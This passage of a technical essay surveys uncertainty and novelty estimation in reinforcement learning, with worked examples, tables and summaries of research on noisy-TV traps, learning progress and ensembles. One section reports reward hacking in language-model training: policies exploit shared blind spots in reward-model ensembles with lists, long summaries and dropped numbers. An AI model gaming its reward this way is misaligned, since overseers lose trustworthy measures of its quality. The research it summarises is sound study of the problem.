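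*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms and doors. An action that otherwise had no effect replaced about half of the next observation with random values. The experimenters ran each method with five random seeds, each with a different arrangement of rooms, and counted how many different states the agent visited.

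RND explored well without the noise but poorly with it. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation also explored poorly with the noise. An agent whose bonus was the disagreement among an ensemble of networks predicting the next observation kept its advantage over an agent without a bonus. That fits the coin example, because all the networks can learn to predict the average of the random values and then agree.

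Ensembles were less reliable in video games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and trained agents on the bonus alone. RND and inverse dynamics features, which were among the best methods without the noise, were both vulnerable to it. Ensembles did not reliably avoid the trap either, and in Mario they did considerably worse when random pixels replaced the photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimates break down when a trap contains very many new states. One likely reason is that the networks predict the next frame from the current one. When the current frame is random noise, they receive an input they have never seen, and nothing in their training makes their predictions agree.

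The trap can also occur without an experimenter adding it. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent using inverse dynamics features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or the banks' new locations. The trap had little effect on most of the other methods, though they didn't explore the maze particularly well either.

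### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a network with two outputs, one predicting the next observation and the other predicting the variance of the error in that prediction. The exploration bonus is the squared error minus λ times the predicted variance. If the next observation is a fair coin flip coded as 0 or 1, a fully trained network predicts 0.5. The squared error and the predicted variance are then both 0.25, so the bonus is zero when λ = 1.

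For a single pixel with squared error e² and predicted variance v, the network minimises

$$\frac{e^2}{v} + \kappa \ln v.$$

The first term raises the predicted variance where errors are large, and the second keeps it from growing without limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = (average of e²)/κ, so the predicted variance is right for κ = 1 and ten times too large for κ = 0.1.

The method explored almost as well with the noise as without it in MiniGrid, and it was the only one that didn't fail badly in Mario with random pixels. But the MiniGrid result depended on the wrong value of κ. With λ = 1, an early version of the program visited the following numbers of new states:

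| κ | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 3 | 44 |

At κ = 0.1, doubling λ raised both numbers slightly, to 107 with the noise and 115 without it. At κ = 1, where the subtraction should be exact, the agent was trapped. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that MiniGrid observations are mostly empty, so the network tends to predict no variance, and they had to push its predictions up. They also clipped the bonus to between 0 and 1 in case the predictions then became too high. In Mario, with λ = 2, raising κ from 1 to 10 took the agent farther without the noise (1,092 instead of 616) but less far with it (451 instead of 715).

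The variance output learns from the errors of the prediction output, and an error looks the same whether the outcome is random or the network hasn't yet learned to predict it. If the network trains for a long time on a transition that is predictable but hard to learn, the variance output can count the remaining errors as noise, and the bonus disappears while there is still something to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean subtraction of the noise. They add that the variance estimates may be unreliable far from the training data, which is where exploration most depends on them.

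### Rewarding improvement

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement, which Burda and colleagues had considered too expensive to use at scale when they introduced RND. Their method, learning progress monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other, the error model, predicts the logarithm of the squared error that the first network made before its latest update. At each step, the program does the following:

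1. It compares the new observation with the first network's prediction and takes the logarithm of the squared error.
2. It subtracts this from the error model's output, and the difference is the bonus.
3. It stores the observation and the error, and periodically updates both networks.

If an update reduces the error on a predictable transition from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. For a fair coin whose mean the network already predicts, the error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. The method doesn't require an estimate of the noise, because the noise affects both errors.

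Hou and colleagues prove that this bonus is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant. The information gain measures how far the data shift a Bayesian's beliefs about the network's weights. Under a mild condition, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They also show that the comparison needs an expected earlier error because, with the error of a single earlier set of weights, the bonus could be negative even though the agent had learned something.

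The theorem is weaker than it sounds. The information gain only sets a lower bound on the bonus, so the bonus can be large even when the gain is small. The bonus in the theorem averages over all weights the prior allows, whereas the algorithm averages over recorded errors of one network. The analysis also assumes independent Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, which a noisy television violates because it is much noisier than its surroundings. Hou and colleagues say that the case without the Gaussian assumption is hard to analyse, and they rely on experiments instead.

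The simplest experiment by Mavor-Parker and colleagues used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Their own bonus took about 400, and until then it was higher for the random pairs, so an agent would have preferred them. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, kept giving the random pairs a higher bonus.

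The next test was a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 positions, where the agents received only their bonuses. Over ten runs, the learning-progress agent visited the most positions both with a wall of random pixels in the middle room (1,434) and with random photographs that appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing (1,340). Without noise, the method based on dissimilar observations was slightly ahead, at 1,276. The learning-progress agent's average of 1,348 over the three conditions implies that it visited about 1,270 positions without noise. Since it explored more with the noisy wall than without noise, some of these differences may be due to chance.

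A test with a simulated car in a valley gives a clearer picture of the trade-off. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and added a control that froze the car and showed random readings. The table gives the average percentage of cells visited over five runs:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
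| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Subtracted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced exploration least for the learning-progress method, but without noise the ensemble explored more. With noise, the difference between the two was smaller than the learning-progress method's standard deviation of 14.6. Subtracting the predicted noise did badly both with and without noise, which suggests that this method depends heavily on its settings.

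In Atari games with the game reward included, learning progress had the best score in four of six comparisons. With the noise switched on, its score fell by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down, and hardly changed in Ms. Pac-Man. One competitor had the best score in Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with it. These are good results for exploration, but an experimenter added the noise in one block, whereas natural randomness, as in Bank Heist, is mixed with things the agent can learn.

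### Replaying noise

The same confusion can occur when an agent learns from stored experience. Many agents keep past transitions in memory and train more often on those where the value estimate is far from its target. If rewards are random, this distance stays large even when the estimate is right, so the agent keeps replaying transitions from which it learns nothing.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, E, from aleatoric uncertainty, A, with an ensemble of models. Each member estimates the distribution of future reward by its quantiles, such as the value that the reward falls below a quarter of the time. Differences between members on the same quantile indicate E. Averaging each quantile over the members and measuring the spread between these averages indicates A.

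Suppose two members use two quantiles each. One gives 0 and 10, the other 2 and 12. The members differ by 2 on each quantile, so E, the variance between them, is 1. The averaged quantiles are 1 and 11, so A is 25. For another transition, the members give 4 and 6, and 6 and 8. E is again 1, but A is now only 1. One more observation of the second transition is worth much more, because it contains less noise. For Gaussian beliefs and noise, an observation reduces the entropy of the beliefs by

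$$\tfrac12\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{E}{A}\Bigr),$$

which is 0.02 for the first transition and 0.35 for the second. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues replay transitions in proportion to a power of this number.

The method also adds the squared distance between the average estimate and the value target to E, so that the priority doesn't vanish when all members agree on a wrong value. As a result, E includes some of the noise. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, fully trained members agree on the quantiles 0 and 1, so A is 0.25 and disagreement adds nothing to E. But each payoff differs from the average estimate by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to E. The priority is then ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, no matter how often the agent has seen the coin. Dividing by A at least prevents the priority from growing with the amount of noise.

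In a test with five levers with the same average payoff, each noisier than the last, the usual priority rule replayed the noisiest lever too often. The new rule learned the averages almost as fast as one that used the true errors, which an agent can't normally know. It also beat a rule based on counts, which doesn't account for noisy levers taking longer to learn. On 57 Atari games with three runs each, the new rule had a higher median score than the usual rule with the same ensemble, so the improvement came from the rule and not from the ensemble.

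### The cautious agent's permanent alarm

A cautious agent reacts to noise by avoiding it or asking for help. Suppose a delivery robot stops and calls a supervisor whenever its prediction error exceeds 0.1, and its route passes a flickering sign that always causes an error of 0.25. If the robot passes the sign 50 times a day, it calls 50 times a day, because the supervisor's answers never reduce the error. The robot either stops doing useful work or uses up the supervisor's attention on the sign.

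Raising the threshold to 0.3 stops the calls caused by noise in one place, but it can make the robot miss novelty in another. Suppose a lift door on the route normally causes an error of 0.01. One day the door jams half open and the error rises to 0.2. This is twenty times the usual error at the door, but the robot drives on because it is below the new threshold.

The remedies for exploration don't carry over directly to a cautious agent, which has to decide before it acts. Subtracting noise and measuring learning progress both require the observation that follows an action. In offline learning, the penalty must also cover actions that the data don't contain. The agent could train another network to predict these bonuses, but that network would have to extrapolate to the same unfamiliar actions.

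Learning progress is also flawed as a penalty because it is zero both where the agent has mastered the situation and where it has failed to learn anything. If a robot's model can't capture how its wheels behave on ice, its errors there are large but don't fall, so the penalty for driving on ice is zero. Zero is a suitable exploration bonus there, since more driving won't improve the model, but a cautious agent needs a penalty that keeps it off the ice.

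Separating E and A in an ensemble is better suited to caution. Neither requires the distance to the value target, so the agent can compute both before acting and respond to each separately. A high E is a reason to ask for help or gather data. A high A can also be a reason for caution, as with a familiar lever that gives a reward of either 100 or −100, but asking about that lever again won't make it safer.

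## Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Suppose the five members of an ensemble value an action at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, but the true value is −100 because the action sends a robot down a flight of stairs. The mean is 10.0 and the standard deviation is 0.14. A cautious agent that scores actions by the mean minus two standard deviations gives this one 9.7, so it prefers it to a familiar action worth 9. The agent would have to subtract about 780 standard deviations to bring the estimate down to −100.

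Disagreement measures the variance across members and leaves out any error they all share. In the example, the members' average squared error is 12,100.02, of which the shared error of 110 accounts for 12,100 and the variance for 0.02. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that many published uncertainty measures come from the same kind of sum, in which an expected loss equals a bias term plus an epistemic and an aleatoric term. An agent can compute the last two terms from its own models, but the bias term depends on the truth.

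A cleverer calculation on the members' outputs would not help. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for panels of models that score answers. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the member's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Scores near 10 therefore fit a true quality of 10 with errors near 0 just as well as a true quality of −100 with errors near 110. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

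Members usually share only part of their error. If each of J members has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),$$

while their expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

The same formulas give an effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is how many independent members would produce an equally accurate mean. For five members with σ² = 1:

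| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises, the mean becomes less accurate and the members agree more. In a small test with real models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel.

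### The same data and the same way of generalising

Members that train on the same data have the same gaps in their experience, and resampling doesn't fill them, as with the lever that paid nothing in 20 pulls. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) trained ensembles of value networks on fixed datasets and found this problem. If a dataset contained only expert behaviour, disagreement could be too weak a penalty, so they had to add one like CQL's, which doesn't depend on disagreement. They suggest that an ensemble can't judge poor actions accurately if the data contain none.

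The members' predictions inside a gap depend on their architecture. For example, ReLU networks without bias terms can all extrapolate along the same straight line. Graph neural networks are a more detailed example. They make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as points on a road network, or about whole graphs, such as molecules. Each layer updates a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours.

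In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five graph neural networks on eight datasets. The members differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. In computer vision, such an ensemble typically assigns about 20 percent more probability to the correct answers than a single network does. On graphs, the gain was below 1 percent for classification and usually about 5 percent for predicting numbers, with a maximum of roughly 14 percent. For traffic speeds, the ensemble's uncertainty was so poor that it scored worse than a fixed distribution that ignored the input.

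The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which would be unlikely if the weights were almost the same. Vieira and colleagues also kept the ensemble's average prediction but used the variance output of one randomly chosen member. This did nearly as well as the full ensemble on two of three datasets, so most of the benefit came from averaging the predictions rather than from the members' disagreement.

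Vieira and colleagues also tested the ensembles on nodes in denser neighbourhoods than those in the training data. On one dataset, the ensemble explained 36 percent of the variation, down from 60 percent. Its gain over a single network stayed below 3 percent, and they conclude from this that the members kept agreeing as their errors grew. This evidence is indirect because they report the gain but not how much the members disagreed.

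They trace the agreement to the smoothing effect of combining neighbours, and prove a bound on disagreement that a small example can illustrate. Suppose a graph has three nodes in a row, and every member fits the labels of the two end nodes, 0 and 2, exactly. If a member predicts z for the middle node, the sum of squared differences between neighbours is

$$z^2+(2-z)^2 = 2+2(z-1)^2.$$

If this sum averages at most 2.5 across members, the variance of z can't exceed 0.25. The bound holds even if the true value at the middle node is −100. It applies to any model that fits its training labels and makes smooth predictions. The smoothness can come from the architecture without any support in the data.

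### Several heads on shared layers

Putting several output heads on one network saves computation but gives them more errors in common. If feature collapse in the shared layers makes a wet floor look like a familiar dry one, every head makes the same mistake, and the heads agree on the wet floor as they do on the dry one.

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared ensembles of separate networks with ensembles whose members share layers, using a benchmark where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. The agent learns from recordings of the robot running along arbitrary paths, so it must combine pieces of different recordings into a route. With 64 members, separate networks trained at 11 percent of the speed of a single network, while 64 heads on shared layers trained at 88 percent. But the shared-layer version failed in most settings, as did two other ways of saving computation.

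The earlier successes of Bootstrapped DQN show that heads on shared layers can still be useful for exploration. For reward models used with language models, however, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which an ensemble of separate low-rank adjustments to a network's weights resisted exploitation better than an ensemble of simple heads.

### Shared and independent value targets

An agent that uses an ensemble for caution can subtract the standard deviation at two different points. It can do so inside the value target, so that all members train towards the same pessimistic number,

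$$r+\gamma\,\bigl(\text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s',a')-\text{std}_i\,Q_i(s',a')\bigr).$$

An algorithm can also give each ensemble member i its own target, r + γQᵢ(s′,a′), and subtract the standard deviation only when it uses the finished estimates to improve the policy. Targets shared by all members tend to erase their disagreement. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that shared targets were nonetheless the more common choice, and showed that they can even make the agent optimistic.

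This can happen because lowering a network's target at one input can raise its prediction at another. Suppose a number x describes each situation, and two members estimate value as a straight-line function of x. At x = 1 the value is known to be 10. The situation at x = 2 leads, without reward or discounting, to an unfamiliar one that the members value at 7 and 13, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation 3. After one round of training, the members make the following predictions at x = 0:

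| Targets | Target at x = 2 | Predictions at x = 0 | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 7 for both members | 13 and 13 | 13 |
| Independent | 7 and 13 | 13 and 7 | 7 |

The shared target lowers the value at x = 2 by 3, which tilts the line and raises the prediction at x = 0 by 3. Both members make this error, so subtracting their standard deviation doesn't correct it. With independent targets, the lines tilt in opposite directions and the members disagree.

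The theorem of Ghasemipour and colleagues covers infinitely wide networks that evaluate a fixed policy. Let the matrix C hold the weights with which the network extrapolates from the recorded state-action pairs to the next ones, and let B = I + γC + γ²C² + …, which carries values back through the data. Let d be the part of a member's random starting function that remains at the next pairs after one round of fitting. In the limit of many rounds, the two methods subtract

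$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[(Bd)^2\bigr]}\ \text{(independent)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad B\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[d^2\bigr]}\ \text{(shared)},$$

where the averages run over members. The independent penalty is a square root and can't be negative. The shared penalty multiplies standard deviations by B, which can contain negative numbers. In the straight-line example, the prediction at x = 0 is twice the value at x = 1 *minus* the value at x = 2.

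To see how often this happens, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear value estimates and discarded the runs in which the values would have diverged. In 221 runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one state and action.

Independent targets guarantee only that the cautious estimate is no higher than the ensemble's mean, not that it is below the true value. If all five members estimate the stairs' value at about 10 for some other reason, the cautious estimate will stay near 10 even with independent targets.

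In the mazes, independent targets made a large difference. The table gives scores out of 100 for two kinds of recorded data, with CQL and a second offline method, IQL, for comparison:

| Maze and data | 64 members | 4 members | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 89.6 | 83.0 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 88.6 | 83.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| Large, "play" | 72.6 | 46.8 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
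| Large, "diverse" | 71.4 | 58.2 | 14.9 | 47.5 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each maze, which favours it somewhat. But ensembles with shared targets failed completely in these mazes, with both 4 and 64 members, although the two methods' code differed by only two lines. On simpler walking and running tasks, four members that shared the minimum as their target did as well as four with independent targets. With 64 members, the shared-minimum version got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

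### Whether larger networks agree more

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and made the networks progressively wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like an average of many smaller ones. If the predictions of small networks vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, averages of 100 of them have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Two wide networks would then agree closely on the small networks' average prediction, even if it is wrong. Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement. The results partly support the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, do not prove it.

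Lower disagreement doesn't always make the estimate less useful. The wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from clothing, because disagreement fell for both. Ranking inputs by novelty can therefore still work in a larger network, but a threshold chosen for a small network would miss novel inputs there. Kirsch also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which the ranking was worse for wider networks trained on small photographs.

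It is less clear whether infinitely wide networks would still disagree. Kirsch argues that infinitely wide networks of the same architecture all learn the same function, so their disagreement disappears. The theorems of Ghasemipour and colleagues and of Zanger and colleagues contradict this, because the members' random starting functions still make them differ away from the data. The graph networks agreed with at most a few hundred units per layer, so networks don't have to be large to agree.

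### Reward models that share a weakness

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that the reward model overrates. This problem is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help, because an answer that exploits an error only one member makes will get a low score from the others.

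Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models per task and size. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about answers optimised to score well on one of them, especially when the reward models came from different initial training runs.

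In a task of summarising online posts, the language model wrote several summaries, and either a single reward model or an ensemble of five picked the best. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of the time on average. Those chosen by an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3 percent of the time, and those chosen by an ensemble whose members had separate initial training runs won 90 percent.

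Even the most varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more of the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation pushes answers far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

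Shared data can cause the same problem in evaluation. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, and evaluating with it showed less reward hacking than evaluating with a separate language model that had not seen them. The two evaluators also differed in other ways, so the shared data may not be the whole explanation.

Later work adds other ways to combine or replace the members' scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that taking the lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. If one of the five members had valued the stairs at −90, the minimum would have been −90, and so would the mean minus two standard deviations. But every member overestimated the reward for the long summaries and the lists. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in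 RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. This gives a principled rule for caution, but a distribution learned from the same comparisons can also be narrow and centred on the wrong reward.

Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for combining judges' scores on grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a panel of five judge models scored them to choose one. Averaging the five scores led to a correct solution for 10 percent of the test problems, although about 37 percent had a correct solution among the 32. Larger panels did slightly better than single judges and overrated the chosen solutions less. Taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement gave no clear improvement over averaging.

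### More members and more diversity

Adding members reduces only the independent part of the error. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth two. The shared part matters even more when the agent searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate of the best of K candidates is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

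where v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For 32 candidates and σ² = 1, going from five members to infinitely many lowers this bound from 1.18 to zero if their errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only from 2.04 to 1.86. The graph networks showed a similar limit in practice, as ensembles of ten gave virtually the same results as ensembles of five.

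A designer can also force the members to differ by rewarding disagreement during training. The squared error of the ensemble's mean equals the members' average squared error minus their variance. If the true value is 10 and two members predict 9 and 11, each has a squared error of 1, their variance is 1, and their mean has no error. Rewarding disagreement therefore improves the mean only if it increases the variance by more than it increases the members' average squared error.

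Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this trade-off on nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Encouraging disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but made ensembles of large ones worse. Large networks are usually right and confident, so there is little room for harmless disagreement. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, they can differ noticeably only if one of them becomes less accurate. Abe and colleagues measured prediction quality, not how well disagreement reveals novelty, so their result doesn't rule out encouraging disagreement to estimate novelty.

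They also left out methods that push members apart in their weights or internal features, as some repulsive ensembles do. Pushing members' weights apart may not make their outputs differ, because the graph networks had very different weights and still computed nearly the same function. Pushing the outputs apart avoids this problem, but the designer has to choose the inputs at which to do it.

Random diversity can also miss the error. Suppose there are 1,000 independent ways a member could change its predictions without fitting the data any worse, and only one of them concerns the stairs. A random change of total size 1 then has a typical component of only about 0.03 (1/√1000) in that direction, so the members can differ widely overall while still agreeing about the stairs. Forcing more diversity would eventually make them disagree there, but they would disagree just as much about harmless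 actions that the data don't cover, and the agent would avoid those too. Fixed random prior functions have the same limitation, because they contain no information about which of the members' shared assumptions is false.

Varying the data or architecture is more promising because it can change those assumptions, but the gains so far are modest. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 image classifiers and found that mixing architectures improved predictions only slightly. Using more accurate networks helped much more, even though their predictions differed less. Separate initial training runs helped the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, but the models still all gave high scores to lists and long summaries. The panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent members, even though it included models from different families.

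A single observation from a gap in the training data can help more than a random change to the ensemble's members. If the data include one fall down the stairs, members that fit it will lower their value estimates there. A cautious agent shouldn't collect that observation itself, but a simulator or a human mentor could provide it. Someone first has to suspect that the stairs matter, though, because the members' agreement gives no sign that the observation is needed.

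### The case for ensembles

Despite these problems, ensembles often do better than estimates that need less compute. In the test where an agent had to refuse tasks it was likely to fail, a large ensemble scored far higher than plain RND, although a single pair of networks designed for value uncertainty did as well as the ensemble.

The maze results also favour large ensembles. Over six mazes, including two small ones not shown in the table, the 64-member ensemble of Ghasemipour and colleagues averages 83.6, compared with 76.6 for Nikulin and colleagues' version of RND, 63.0 for IQL and 50.6 for CQL. With only four members, the ensemble averages 74.4, slightly below RND. Its advantage over RND therefore depended on the larger ensemble, which took about nine times as long to train as a single network.

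## Testing the estimate and setting a threshold

Most papers test a novelty estimate by adding it to an agent's reward and reporting the game score. That score depends on the whole agent, not just the estimate, so a designer who needs to know whether the estimate is high where the agent lacks experience has to test that directly. The designer must then choose a threshold above which the agent treats a situation as novel.

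### What a game score measures

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared exploration bonuses in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, giving every method the same learning agent, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames of Atari play. They later extended the comparison to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021).

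In Montezuma's Revenge, the game used to tune the bonuses, RND and pseudo-counts from CTS and PixelCNN each averaged close to 5,000 points over five runs. All three did far better than ε-greedy, but RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. In six other games considered hard to explore, ε-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, and in Gravitar it did clearly better. CTS pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy in four of five mostly easy games. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt about as much in others.

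Taïga and colleagues tested whether poor tuning or too little training explained the bonuses' weak results. When they tuned CTS and RND on five other games, the advantage of CTS over ε-greedy in one of them, Seaquest, rose from 120 to 140 percent, but neither bonus did better in easy games outside the tuning set. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either. However, their RND agent used only the bonus and left out other techniques from the original RND paper that had contributed a lot to its scores. The comparison therefore isolates the bonuses but does not show how well the complete RND agent would have done.

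Several games were labeled "hard" because an early DQN with ε-greedy exploration failed at them. Rainbow did much better with the same exploration rule, so a higher score in these games may be weak evidence of better exploration. It is even weaker evidence that a novelty estimate is accurate. PixelCNN pseudo-counts reached one of the top scores in Montezuma's Revenge but were badly inaccurate in the grid world of Lobel and colleagues. NoisyNet was the only method that seemed to improve clearly on ε-greedy across all 60 games, but it had failed as badly as dropout on the large grids of Osband and colleagues.

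The score also depends on β, the weight of the bonus. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, varied β from 0 to 5 in a small four-room world and measured how widely the agent spread its visits. At 5, the agent practically ignored the real reward until the bonus had faded. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a badly weighted bonus can do worse than no bonus. Which kind of bonus works better also depends on the environment. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a comparison in which bonuses that reset each episode did better when the tasks had little in common, while bonuses based on the agent's whole history did better when the tasks shared more structure.

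An accurate estimate can also produce poor exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent can use its first action to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but this permanently switches off a display of random digits and colours. The pseudo-counts in this example are accurate, but over any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total count bonus keeps the display on instead of finding out about the alarm. A poor score, like a good one, is therefore weak evidence about whether an estimate is accurate.

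### Comparing the estimate with true counts

A designer can build a small environment in which the agent sees only images while the program records which state each image shows, as Lobel and colleagues did. After training, the designer can plot the bonus against the true number of visits N on logarithmic axes. A bonus proportional to 1/√N gives a straight line with slope −1/2. Such a bonus might fall from 0.5 after 4 visits to 0.05 after 400. An estimate that falls from 0.5 to 0.005 over the same range has a slope of −1, and Kolter and Ng showed that this decay is too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee.

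The average estimate can look right while the estimates for individual states are badly wrong. Suppose the correct bonus for states visited 100 times is 0.1, but the estimates range from 0.02 to 0.5. These extremes correspond to counts of 2,500 and 4. For a cautious agent, the low estimate is the dangerous one, because the agent would treat the state as 25 times as familiar as it is. The designer should therefore report the lowest estimates at each count as well as the average.

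Exact counts are the right reference only if visiting one state gives no information about another. An estimate that correctly generalises between two views of the same corridor will differ from the exact counts. The designer can instead count visits to groups of states that are equivalent for the task, but this requires knowing the groups.

### Comparing the estimate with an exact posterior

On small regression problems, the estimate can be compared with the exact posterior from a Gaussian process or a linear model. This comparison showed that dropout doesn't become more uncertain in a gap in the data. It also tests the scale of the estimate, which a ranking of states doesn't.

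The designer can test the estimate by drawing many functions from the prior, giving the learner a few noisy observations of each, and counting how often the true value lies within two estimated standard deviations of the prediction. For an exact normal posterior, this happens about 95 percent of the time, but the rate falls to about 68 percent if the estimated standard deviation is half the correct one. The designer should count separately near the data and in the gaps, because overestimates in one place can hide underestimates in the other.

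An estimate can be correct for each state and still be wrong about how the errors at two states are related. Suppose the values of two actions each have a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are always identical, the agent knows exactly how much better one action is than the other. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41. An agent choosing between the actions needs to distinguish these cases, so a test for this use should also compare the distribution of differences.

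### Leaving out a region

Where no exact answer exists, the designer can remove part of the environment from the training data and check whether the estimate rises there. The test should focus on situations where the agent's predictions are wrong, because under the definition of missed novelty, a low estimate is not an error if the agent generalises correctly to a room it has never seen.

A common summary of a novelty estimate's performance is the probability that a random unfamiliar situation gets a higher estimate than a random familiar one. Two estimates can have the same summary but differ in how well they let a cautious agent catch unfamiliar situations. Suppose 95 percent of unfamiliar situations score above every familiar one, but the other 5 percent score below them all. The summary is 0.95, and no threshold catches those 5 percent without also flagging every familiar situation. Now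 suppose 5 percent of familiar situations score above every unfamiliar one, and the rest score below them all. The summary is again 0.95, but a threshold can catch every unfamiliar situation with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

The number of test situations limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If an estimate flags all of 50 independent unfamiliar situations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 situations without a miss. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of novelty that the designer thought to leave out of training.

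Charpentier and colleagues ran tests of this kind on four types of estimate, each attached to a DQN: dropout, ensembles, deep kernel learning and evidential networks. An evidential network converts the density of a state's features into an amount of evidence n, then takes a weighted average of its prediction and a prior that counts as one observation. The prior's weight is 1 percent when n = 99 and 100 percent when n = 0.

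The experiments used agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-part arm and land a spacecraft, with five random seeds each. During training, only the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell as the agent gained experience. After training, Gaussian noise replaced the states. Deep kernel learning and evidential networks detected the change very well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. Raising the ensemble from 10 to 80 networks made little difference.

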